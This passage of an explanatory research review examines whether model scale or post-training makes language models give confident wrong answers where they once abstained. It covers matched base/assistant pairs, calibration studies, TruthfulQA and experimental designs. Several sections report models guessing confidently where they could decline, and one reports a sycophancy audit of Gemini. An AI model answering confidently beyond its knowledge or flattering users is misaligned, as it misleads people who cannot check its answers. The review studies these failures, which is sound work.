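Some of the prompts also discouraged abstention. The examples for the transforms task include the instruction "Do not generate any explanation or anything else apart from the requested output", and a science prompt requires the model to give the correct option from a list. An assistant that follows instructions well would be right to answer in both cases, while a base model would be more likely to ignore the instruction. Some of the drop in avoidance may therefore come from models following the prompt. Zhou and colleagues wanted realistic prompts, and people do write such instructions, but these prompts are a poor test of whether a model would abstain if allowed to.

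The tasks are also not well suited to studying what models know. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that anagrams, additions and geographical puzzles are especially difficult for language models and that few people use them for such tasks. Getting one digit wrong in a 60-digit sum is a procedural error, and a model may have less reason to answer "I don't know" there than when asked for the birthplace of someone absent from its training data.

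### Why the loss still matters to users

Even if the base models were never cautious, irrelevant text is less misleading than a wrong answer because nobody mistakes it for a right one. The early models failed at simple sums so regularly that nobody used them as calculators. Once models could add long numbers, people had a reason to rely on them and could be misled by the occasional error.

A second human study tested whether people notice such failures. Participants saw a question with a model's output and marked it as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues were most concerned about wrong outputs that participants accepted as correct. These were rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Checking an anagram only requires comparing its letters with those in the puzzle, but checking a claim about the largest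 city within 98 km of Altea requires a map and population figures.

People could tell which questions were difficult, but they did not become more suspicious of the answers as the questions got harder. They often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions, even though they could have said they weren't sure. Futurism reported that participants misjudged the accuracy of answers between 10% and 40% of the time. That range may include correct answers they rejected as well as wrong answers they accepted, so it doesn't measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

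The participants were mostly non-experts, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A chemist would presumably catch more errors in answers to the graduate-level chemistry questions. But people often consult chatbots about things they don't know well, so non-experts are a reasonable group to test. Their results support the study's practical warning that when plausible failures replace obvious ones, users must find more of the errors themselves, and many do it badly.

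### What the pairs can say about each cause

The nine pairs are good evidence that some kind of post-training reduces avoidance and adds wrong answers. They are much weaker evidence about RLHF, which people often blame for overconfident chatbots, because six of them are BLOOM pairs and BLOOMz had no training on human feedback. Its developers fine-tuned it on a mixture of tasks, each with a target output to imitate. A model could easily learn from this to always answer in the expected form, without any reward for sounding sure.

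The three remaining pairs are LLaMA-2 models, whose post-training combined supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and several kinds of safety training, some of which teach a model to refuse. The pairs show only the net effect of all these steps, and the move from avoidance to wrong answers was weaker in the LLaMA family. Zhou and colleagues describe that move as clear based on a comparison of the first LLaMA models with the last. The largest LLaMA-2 chat model differs from the smallest original LLaMA in post-training, but it also has ten times as many parameters and was trained on twice as much text.

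OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation went into any of the post-trained GPT models, so they are missing from the plot that separates the effects of scale and post-training. Avoidance nearly disappears in GPT-4, which is the study's most striking result but one of the hardest to explain, because GPT-4's size, training data and exact RLHF method are unknown. The earlier GPT models are a little more informative. The largest GPT-3 base model and the three text-davinci models all have 175 billion parameters, so post-training probably caused at least some of the change between them. But the amount of data and computation behind the text-davinci models is unknown, so they don't form matched pairs with the base model.

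GPT-3.5-turbo probably has the same number of parameters as text-davinci-003, although OpenAI never confirmed it. If so, model size doesn't explain the small rise in avoidance between them, and a new post-training recipe or the moderation filter that OpenAI added could have caused it. If post-training was the cause, it has both raised and lowered avoidance within a single model line.

The evidence on scale has a different weakness, because computation varies with model family. The eight base models with the least computation are all GPT-3 or BLOOM models, and seven of the nine with the most are LLaMA models. A trend across all 17 therefore partly compares Meta's training text and methods with those of OpenAI and BigScience. The problem is worse for the post-trained models, where the five with the least computation are all BLOOMz models and three of the four with the most are LLaMA-2 chat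 models. An apparent effect of scale there could be an effect of switching from multitask fine-tuning to RLHF.

Comparisons within a model family avoid this problem. BLOOM covers a roughly 300-fold range of computation and the GPT-3 base models a nearly 500-fold range, with almost the same amount of training text at every size. LLaMA-2 covers only about a tenfold range. Later evidence suggests that size matters little for models that have already been post-trained. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets that test when models abstain, found almost no effect of scale on average abstention among instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1.

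The rise in wrong answers with scale among base models is ambiguous in the same way as the effect of post-training. A larger base model is better at recognising that a question calls for an answer and at producing something in the right form. It would then give more wrong answers simply because it gives more answers, even if it treated questions it can't answer no differently. Without a breakdown of what the smaller models wrote when they didn't answer, the 2024 study's results can't be used to distinguish this explanation from a change in how larger models treat questions they can't answer.

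The BLOOM pairs are also slightly mismatched because the researchers ran BLOOMz, but not BLOOM, at reduced numerical precision to fit it on one machine. Reduced precision can make a model slightly less accurate, but it is unlikely to explain a large drop in avoidance.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effects may come from developers' pursuit of high benchmark scores and assistants that look diligent. They note that post-training had usually penalised answers that hedge or seem uncertain, but they don't conclude that larger or post-trained models must be less reliable. In a less restrained press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, says that language models are "becoming increasingly unreliable from a human point of view". This fits the findings on wrong answers and easy questions, but not the gains in accuracy and stability.

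### The follow-up on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini, early versions of its first reasoning model. Kaltenbrunner thought writing out a chain of thought might reduce some of the problems. Haya tried o1-preview by hand on example prompts from the paper and found that it did significantly better on problems GPT-4 had failed.

After newer models were released, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published an online document of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which needs an extra m, instead of "yummy". To test avoidance, the researchers used the hardest 1% of tasks in each domain. The two o1 models often worked on these for 50 to more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying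 they couldn't solve the problem. o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave wrong answers to a locality question whose answer was Shiprock.

The document doesn't conflict with Haya's test, because a model can solve many problems its predecessor couldn't and still give wrong answers to problems beyond its ability. But the researchers describe their examples as anecdotal and don't report how many tasks they tried, so nobody can calculate an error rate or a guess rate from them. They also ran three of the four models through ordinary chat interfaces, where the company's settings can affect the response.

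How often a model declines to answer probably also depends heavily on the type of question. In OpenAI's later tests, the full version of o1 seems to have declined a much larger share of questions about people than of general factual questions. So a model that always attempts an anagram may still decline many questions about a person's life.

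## How can an experiment separate scale from post-training?

To separate scale from post-training, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. Companies rarely release sets of models that allow this, so researchers look for suitable openly released models or make new ones by combining parts of existing models.

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What remains uncontrolled |
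|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Post-training as a whole | Parameter count and pretraining | The prompt, and which step of post-training mattered |
| Checkpoints between post-training steps | One step at a time | Parameter count and pretraining | The order of the steps, and the length and style of answers |
| Checkpoints during pretraining | Amount of training text | Parameter count, no post-training | Training settings that change during the run |
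| Several sizes trained on the same data | Parameter count | Training text, no post-training | Whether the trend continues at much larger sizes |
| Regression on training computation | Computation | Only what the researcher adjusts for | Company, release date, data and post-training recipe |

### Changing one thing at a time

A matched pair measures the total effect of post-training at one size, and that effect might differ in a much larger model. Researchers can trace the effect to a particular step if developers release a checkpoint from each step. The Allen Institute did this for Tülu 3, and Huang and colleagues tracked confident errors from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Because the steps come in a fixed order, these checkpoints show the effect of DPO after SFT, but not the effect it would have if applied directly to a base model.

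Post-training can also change the length of answers, which can affect measured confidence when the measure is the average token probability. Suppose a model gives each of the three tokens in a wrong name a probability of 0.97. The geometric mean is 0.97, above the 0.95 threshold that Huang and colleagues use. If the model then learns to put the name in a full sentence, with eight more tokens at 0.85 each, the mean drops to 0.88. The answer no longer counts as a confident error, although the probabilities of the name's tokens haven't changed.

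Studying scale without post-training requires base models of different sizes trained on the same text. Pythia includes eight sizes, the largest with 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same way, with 154 saved checkpoints of each. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, which also come with checkpoints from pretraining. Comparing sizes shows the effect of more parameters, and comparing checkpoints of one size shows the effect of more text. Between commercial generations, parameters and training text usually increase together.

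A checkpoint from halfway through a run isn't quite the same as a finished model trained on half the text, because developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, towards the end of a run. Base models alone also can't show how scale and post-training act together, so Ivgi and colleagues added assistants built from the same families, including the Dolly models, which are post-trained versions of Pythia.

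When no controlled family exists, researchers can fit a line through many models, with computation or general ability on one axis and errors on the other. This is risky because larger models often come from different companies than smaller ones. Suppose company A's two models use 1 and 10 units of computation and both have a guess rate of 40%, while company B's use 100 and 1,000 units and both have a guess rate of 80%. A line fitted through all four rises by 16 points for every tenfold increase in computation, even though more computation made no difference within either company. Letting the line start at a different height for each company would reduce the slope to zero.

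In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared forecasts by about 30 models. More capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster and may suddenly reverse, such as cases in an epidemic. But capability rises with release date and varies with architecture, RLHF and each company's habits, so this comparison alone couldn't separate scale from post-training. They therefore adjusted for company, checked that the pattern held among OpenAI's models alone, and compared base and post-trained versions of one model family at two sizes.

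### Two sizes, each with and without post-training

This last design, a two-by-two, consists of two matched pairs. It measures the effect of post-training at each size, the effect of size before and after post-training, and the interaction between them, which is how much the effect of one depends on the other.

Huang and colleagues, for example, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. They asked each model about 22,000 factual questions and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The table gives each effect in percentage points and as a ratio. The ratios are calculated from the counts because the rounded figure of 0.2% is too imprecise.

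| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 (0.2%) | 104 (0.5%) | +0.3 points, ×2.1 |
| Post-trained | 1,768 (7.9%) | 2,061 (9.3%) | +1.4 points, ×1.2 |
| Effect of post-training | +7.7 points, ×35 | +8.8 points, ×20 | Interaction: +1.1 points, ×0.56 |

The interaction is positive when measured in points but negative when measured in ratios. Post-training added 1.1 points more at 14B than at 8B, but it multiplied the errors by 20 at 14B and by 35 at 8B.

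Both descriptions of the four numbers are correct. If the two effects added, the post-trained 14B model would have made 104 + 1,718 = 1,822 confident errors. If they multiplied, it would have made about 3,680. It made 2,061, which is more than the first figure and far fewer than the second. A claim that scale "amplifies" or "dampens" the effect of post-training therefore means little without the unit. Points seem more useful for estimating how many wrong answers will reach users.

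The ratios are also fragile because the base models made very few errors. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 92 errors before post-training and 924 after for the 8B model, and 113 and 1,130 for the 14B model. By these counts, post-training multiplies errors by about ten at both sizes, so the ratios no longer show an interaction between scale and post-training. The interaction is still positive in percentage points, at about 0.8.

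In both sets of counts, post-training had a much larger effect than size, but the comparison was between a complete post-training process and only a 1.8-fold increase in parameters. Making a model a hundred times larger would take almost eight such increases, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. The Qwen3 figures can't show the effect of an increase that large.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested matched pairs of models at two sizes in three families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The study measured calibration, so the figures below are expected calibration errors, not counts of confident errors.

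| Family | Smaller model: base → post-trained | Larger model: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.066 → 0.167 | 70B: 0.057 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 0.043 → 0.242 | 30B: 0.040 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.062 → 0.421 | 27B: 0.103 → 0.245 |

Post-training made calibration worse in all six pairs, but by less in the larger model of each family. This holds whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio.

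Merrill and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models forecast simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention reversed them. At the longest forecasting range, post-training made the forecast score at least ten times worse for 41% of the epidemics at 70B and for 63% at 405B. The two studies don't contradict each other, because picking one of four options and predicting the course of an epidemic are very different tasks. But an interaction between scale and post-training on one measure is poor evidence of the same interaction on another.

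In some cases the effect of size changes direction between base and post-trained models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models state with the confidence implied by their token probabilities. Among base models, the two tended to agree more closely in larger models. Among post-trained models, agreement was flat or fell with size. An interaction like this one remains whether effects are measured in points or ratios, because the order of the models differs between the two groups.

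### Building combinations that nobody trained

A two-by-two comparison uses existing models, but emulated fine-tuning can approximate combinations that haven't been trained, such as large-scale pretraining with small-scale post-training. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*.

It works on the probabilities that models assign to the next token. A small assistant and its base model assign different probabilities to each token, and the ratio between them records what post-training changed. The method applies that ratio to a large base model:

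P(token) ∝ P_large base(token) × P_small assistant(token) / P_small base(token)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The method computes the right-hand side for every possible token, divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1, picks a token, and repeats this for the next one. This is equivalent to adding the difference between the small models' log-probabilities to the large base model's log-probabilities before normalizing.

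The formula comes from a standard description of RLHF, in which training raises a reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its base. The best solution multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For any assistant and its base, one can therefore use the ratio of their probabilities to calculate a reward that would have produced that ratio. The method assumes that the ratio from a small pair is a fair substitute for the ratio that post-training would produce in a large model.

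Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The numbers here are invented, and for simplicity there are only three possible answers.

| Answer | Large base | Small base | Small assistant | Assistant/base ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.74 |
| New York | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.19 |
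| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The small assistant answers the question with a place but can't identify the right one. The large base model is four times as likely to answer Paris as New York, but it is just as likely to give a year as a place. Combining the two produces a place and keeps the four-to-one ratio of Paris to New York.

The reverse combination gives a small base model the change that post-training made to a large one. The researchers tried both combinations on three model families, including Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon at 7 and 180 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 rated how factual and how helpful the responses were, and the researchers rescaled the scores so that the small assistant scored 0 and the large assistant 1.

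Large-scale pretraining with small-scale post-training achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality. Small-scale pretraining with large-scale post-training mostly improved helpfulness. This supports the common view that models get their knowledge from pretraining, while post-training shapes how they respond.

It is weaker evidence about confident errors. A response can contain fewer factual errors because the model has learned more facts or because it makes fewer claims, and the factuality score doesn't separate the two. The borrowed ratio may also be a poor fit for abstention. If a small assistant has learned to decline a question because its base model couldn't answer it, the ratio will make the large model more likely to decline as well, even if the large model can answer it. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. In a check on 100 responses, GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of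 the time on whether a response contained a factual error, although GPT-4 was right in 77% of the 30 disagreements that were examined more closely.

### Turning post-training up and down

A base model and its assistant have the same number of parameters, so one can average them number by number:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) × θ_base + λ × θ_assistant

Here θ stands for the full set of parameters. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, setting it to 1 gives the assistant, and values in between give a blend of the two without further training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) uses such blends to vary the strength of post-training while holding size and pretraining fixed. Its main results come from blends along an arc between the two models, but blends along a straight line gave a similar pattern.

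They tested the blends on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% |
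| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% |

The calibration error rises steadily with the assistant's share of the blend, which is good evidence that the change in parameters causes the increase. The last tenth of the shift toward the assistant accounts for a fifth of the total increase but adds less than one point on IFEval, so at least some of the calibration loss isn't necessary for following instructions.

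Hu and colleagues traced the loss to higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% in the base models to over 90% in the assistants, without a comparable gain in accuracy.

A blend isn't the same as a model that had less post-training. Blending weakens SFT, RLHF and every other step at once, and nobody knows whether a shorter training run would pass through the same points. The line also has no useful meaning beyond the assistant, where IFEval accuracy fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2. Because the calibration tests are multiple-choice, they can't show whether a blend would decline to answer more often.

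The matched pairs in the same study give mixed support to the finding that post-training does less damage to larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, the assistants' calibration error fell from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.48 at 27 billion, which fits the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. In Qwen2.5, the assistants' error rose from 0.33 at 1.5 billion to 0.45 at 7 billion, while the base models' error stayed at about 0.06.

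### Keeping the comparison fair

Even a comparison of well-matched models can be misleading if it effectively tests them on different questions. The guess rate has this problem because a more accurate model fails on different questions than a less accurate one.

Suppose a test has 60 ordinary questions and 40 with a tempting wrong answer. When a model doesn't know the answer to an ordinary question, it declines half the time, but it always gives the tempting wrong answer to the other 40. A small model knows 20 of the ordinary answers. It declines 20 questions and gets 60 wrong, so its guess rate is 60 of the 80 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 75%. A larger model with the same habits knows 50 of the ordinary answers. It declines five questions and gets 45 wrong, so its guess rate is 45/50, or 90%. The larger model's guess rate is 15 points higher, although it is no more likely to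 guess when it doesn't know the answer to either kind of question.

With a fixed set of unanswerable questions, every model's guess rate covers the same questions, because no model can answer any of them correctly. Ivgi and colleagues made such a set by taking prompts that ask for a list, such as manga drawn by a particular artist, and replacing the real subjects with invented ones. *AbstentionBench* is broader and includes questions that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary details or have no known answer.

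However, the repair changes what the test measures. Noticing that an artist doesn't exist is a different skill from noticing that you can't remember a real artist's work, and post-training could teach a model either skill without the other. The wording of the prompts also matters, because those that Ivgi and colleagues used announce a list of 25 items and supply the number of the first, which leaves little room to decline.

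Prompt format can also confound comparisons within matched pairs. An assistant is usually prompted with a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, while a base model is given plain text. If each model gets its usual format, the two differ in both parameters and prompt.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the chat template matters. The base version of Qwen3-8B made 92 high-probability errors, while the assistant made 924 with its chat template and 378 with a plain question-and-answer prompt. Removing the template therefore left 286 of the assistant's 832 extra errors, or about a third. The parameters changed by post-training multiplied the errors by 4.1, and the template multiplied them by another 2.4. The researchers conclude that the parameters matter more than the template, but for this model that holds only when the effects are compared as ratios, not as numbers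 of added errors. The plain prompts also differed, since the base model's included an instruction and two solved examples, while the assistant's contained only the question.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same plain prompt, then added the chat template for the assistant. On average, post-training raised the calibration error by 13.1 points, and the template raised it by another 2.7. The template may matter less in this test because each answer is a single letter, so the template has little chance to change the style.

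A two-by-two design also assumes that both sizes had the same post-training, but developers often adjust the recipe to the size. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained medical models of 7 and 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. The set-up was the same except for a lower learning rate at 14B. A score for faithfulness to the evidence fell by 6.4 points at 7B and by 7.3 points at 14B. Greater size may have caused the extra 0.9-point drop, but the lower learning rate could also have hidden a larger effect of size. Commercial recipes may differ between sizes in many more ways, and companies rarely publish the details.

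### Two sizes of a closed model

Outsiders can't test the base versions of closed models, but many companies sell a larger and a smaller model in each generation. Testing both sizes from two generations gives a two-by-two comparison of size and generation. Generation is not the same as post-training, but the comparison can still rule out simple explanations.

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, did this with Google's Gemini models. The audit measured sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user) rather than factual error. It used 350 prompts, with and without added instructions to put truth before agreement. In some prompts the user demanded praise, and others rested on false premises. A Gemini model scored each response from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

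| Generation | Flash (smaller) | Pro (larger) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.94 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.53 | 1.46 | −0.06 |

The larger model, Pro, was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 but slightly less so in 3.0. Greater size therefore doesn't always make models more sycophantic, and something else that changed between the generations must have mattered. New post-training is a plausible cause. Keough suggests that Google may have switched to a method like DPO, but says this is unconfirmed. The pretraining data and the relative sizes of Pro and Flash could also have changed.

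The reversal depends on a small difference in generation 3.0, and the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the two models whose responses determined that generation's Pro score. A comparison with DeepSeek V3 found no sign that the judge scored its own generation more leniently. But the judge's sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with human ratings of 73 responses, made by a panel of Keough and people close to him. The judge also scored truthfulness, but it gave 94% of responses the best possible mark, which leaves little variation for comparing factual errors.

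## Does scale alone turn harmless failures into confident errors?

Scale alone turns some harmless failures into confident errors. When a small base model runs out of facts, it tends to repeat itself, while a larger one, or one trained on more text, is more likely to make something up, even without post-training. But a larger model also runs out of facts less often, and it seems better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The evidence that scale makes confident errors more common overall is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes how models fail.

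### From repetition to invention

Ivgi and colleagues ran the most controlled test. They collected 95 questions, each with a short, complete list of correct answers, and prompted base models for 25 answers, more than any question has. One prompt starts a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The facts are common on the web, so even a weak model should give some correct answers before it runs out of them.

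The researchers classified every item as correct, invented or repeated. One list of 25 planets contains all three kinds. It names the eight planets, adds Pluto, Ceres and three asteroids, then repeats the last four names until it reaches 25.

As the Pythia models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, they gave more correct items and more invented ones, and they repeated themselves less. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same trend, though the comparison covered only two sizes of each. The researchers left out the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because its output was so poor that they suspected a faulty upload.

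Training on more text had a similar effect at a fixed model size. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself, while later checkpoints gave more correct items and more invented ones.

None of the Pythia models abstained on prompts about fictitious subjects, such as a request for 25 manga by the made-up artist Haru Tanemura. Models with fewer than a billion parameters fabricated about 15% of their answers, while larger models fabricated over 30% and gave a smaller share of repeated answers.

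These figures make the small models look more cautious than they were. The scoring counts a wrong item as invented the first time it appears and as repeated after that. If the percentages refer to the 25 places in each list, a small model made up about four titles before it began repeating them, and a larger one about eight. Someone who asked either model for a single manga by Tanemura would probably have received a false title. The test is good evidence that larger models can invent more, but weaker evidence that they give a wrong answer where a smaller model would give none.

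Asking for 25 items doesn't explain the trend. When Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompts, repetitions still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list as Pythia models got larger, and inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

The result was similar when models wrote biographies in ordinary prose. For people whom Wikipedia rarely mentions, larger Pythia models made more claims, and a larger share of those claims were false. This agrees only partly with earlier work that used the same scoring method and found that larger models within a family are generally more precise.

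The way a program picks words from a model's probabilities also affects which errors appear. In most of these tests, the program always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. When the researchers increased the randomness, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model repeated itself less, invented more and gave fewer correct items. Changing this setting after training can therefore turn repetition into invention, much as adding parameters does. The trend with size persisted when the researchers used moderate randomness for every model.

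### The same lists after instruction tuning

Ivgi and colleagues also compared base models with assistants built from them. The assistants generally repeated themselves less and made more things up, so post-training had the same kind of effect as scale. The effect was much stronger in the OLMo and Llama assistants than in the Dolly models, which had less post-training.

Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its assistant version made fewer false claims, but only because it gave fewer items of every kind, often ending the list early or changing the subject. The invented share of the items it did give rose slightly from 48%. Base models can rarely end a text early.

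The researchers told the assistants to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all the assistants invented more with this instruction than without it.

For base models, the researchers instead put three short lists in the prompt, each ending when the correct answers ran out. The behavior of Pythia and OLMo barely changed, and they still invented more than seven items per list on average. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models often stopped, in some cases leaving about 20 of the 25 places empty, although the share of invented items still grew with model size. So some base models can abstain without post-training if the prompt makes stopping the natural continuation.

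### The early TruthfulQA result

Before these tests, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions for *TruthfulQA* and found that larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror. The 6.7-billion-parameter version predicted a million pieces, and the 175-billion-parameter version predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call answers like the last one imitative falsehoods. The superstition appears often on the web, so a model that predicts web text better may be more likely to repeat it. Errors caused by ignorance, by contrast, should become less common as models learn better.

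Part of the result came from the scoring. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided a false statement, so "No comment" and irrelevant truths scored as well as correct answers. Larger models were less truthful but more informative. Uninformative text made the smaller models look better, as it did for the base models in the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, where wrong answers also rose with scale.

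That can't be the whole explanation, since larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where an empty answer is impossible. But no model did much better than random guessing on that version. The researchers had also dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which biased the test against it but doesn't directly explain the decline in other model families.

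The trend has not held up in later tests. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's base models the questions with lettered options visible before they chose, and larger models no longer did worse. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose with size in every family, and the models that scored below chance had under a billion parameters. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 22.4%, compared with about 26% for random guessing.

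The format still matters. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) ranked TruthfulQA answers by the probability that small Llama and Qwen models assigned to their text, and the results were near chance. The early finding therefore seems to reflect a particular kind of question and way of asking it, not a general effect of size.

### Larger models are better judges of their own answers

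*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that correctness on factual tests rose with parameter count in both base and instruction-tuned models, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71. Kadavath and colleagues studied whether larger models are also better at judging which questions they can answer correctly.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens. On a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. It also depended on the format, and was best when the prompt included lettered options and a few solved examples.

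The researchers then had each model judge its own answers. After the model answered a question, a new prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability of "True" served as a confidence score. Answers that scored above 50% were correct much more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The models judged better when the prompt also showed several other answers they had given to the same question. But without solved examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

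Other results in the study help explain why this ability might not reduce confident errors. Replacing the last option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't fix this. Like abstaining, choosing "none of the above" requires a model to reject every specific answer on offer, though the two aren't quite the same.

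Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Larger models may make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes seem to be more plausible, even to another model.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before writing anything, whether they would answer a question correctly. After training only on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia but only 0.606 on story completion, although predictions generally carried over better to new tasks as models grew. The models already had information about whether they would answer correctly, but they needed extra training to report it.

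### Why base models are calibrated at all

By another measure, calibration does not improve with size, mainly because small base models already score well. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris as the capital of France, in any wording, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

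The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Information about training is often unavailable, so the researchers also used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in these base models.

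Their explanation starts from the penalty that pretraining minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a 70% probability on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Counting only whether the favourite was right, the average penalty is

−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

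If the model lowers its confidence to 60%, the penalty drops to 0.673. Training should produce such an easy improvement, but once confidence matches accuracy, changing the confidence can't reduce the penalty further.

The argument works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's own answers. Where the add-on predicted well, the underlying model was also well calibrated. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering, since they couldn't predict which answer the reasoning would produce. In those cases they were underconfident rather than overconfident.

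This theory does not directly depend on model size. The disagreement with Kadavath and colleagues may come from the format, because choosing a letter from a list also tests whether a model understands the task, and small models may not. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect TruthfulQA to be an exception. It also does not cover models after RLHF or DPO.

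### How a model can be uncertain and still answer

Suppose a small base model and a larger one each answer 100 questions. The small model gives its top answer a 10% probability each time, and the larger model gives its top answer 60%. If both are perfectly calibrated and state their top answers as plain fact, the small model makes 90 errors and the larger one makes 40. Scale has more than halved the errors, but the remaining ones are no easier to spot.

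A model's uncertainty shows in the spread of answers it might have given, but a user normally sees only one of them. To decline, a base model must assign high probability to words such as "I don't know". Pretraining ties that probability to how often people write those words after similar questions, which is presumably rare in published text. A gap between how uncertain a model is and how often it declines is therefore to be expected, and several recent studies have found one.

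*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested whether misleading prompts could push models from a right answer to a wrong one. In 81.0% of paired comparisons between base models, the larger one kept a stronger preference for the right answer. However, the rate at which base models switched to a wrong answer showed no significant trend with size. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones switched clearly less often. Post-training seems to have turned a better internal signal into better behaviour in this case, though people usually blame it for the opposite. But resisting a misleading prompt is different from abstaining.

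Models' stated confidence also does not track their accuracy. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every test, regardless of model size. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy rose towards this nearly constant level of confidence, not because they hedged more when they were wrong.

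*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* used models' internal activity to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the separation was stronger in the larger model of each family. On TruthfulQA, the method picked the right answer 38 to 52 percentage points more often than choosing by the answers' probabilities did. But the gain shrank to between 4.8 and 12.9 points when the researchers fitted the method on a science test instead. Much of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore be specific to one set of questions.

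### A lower bound on errors from pretraining

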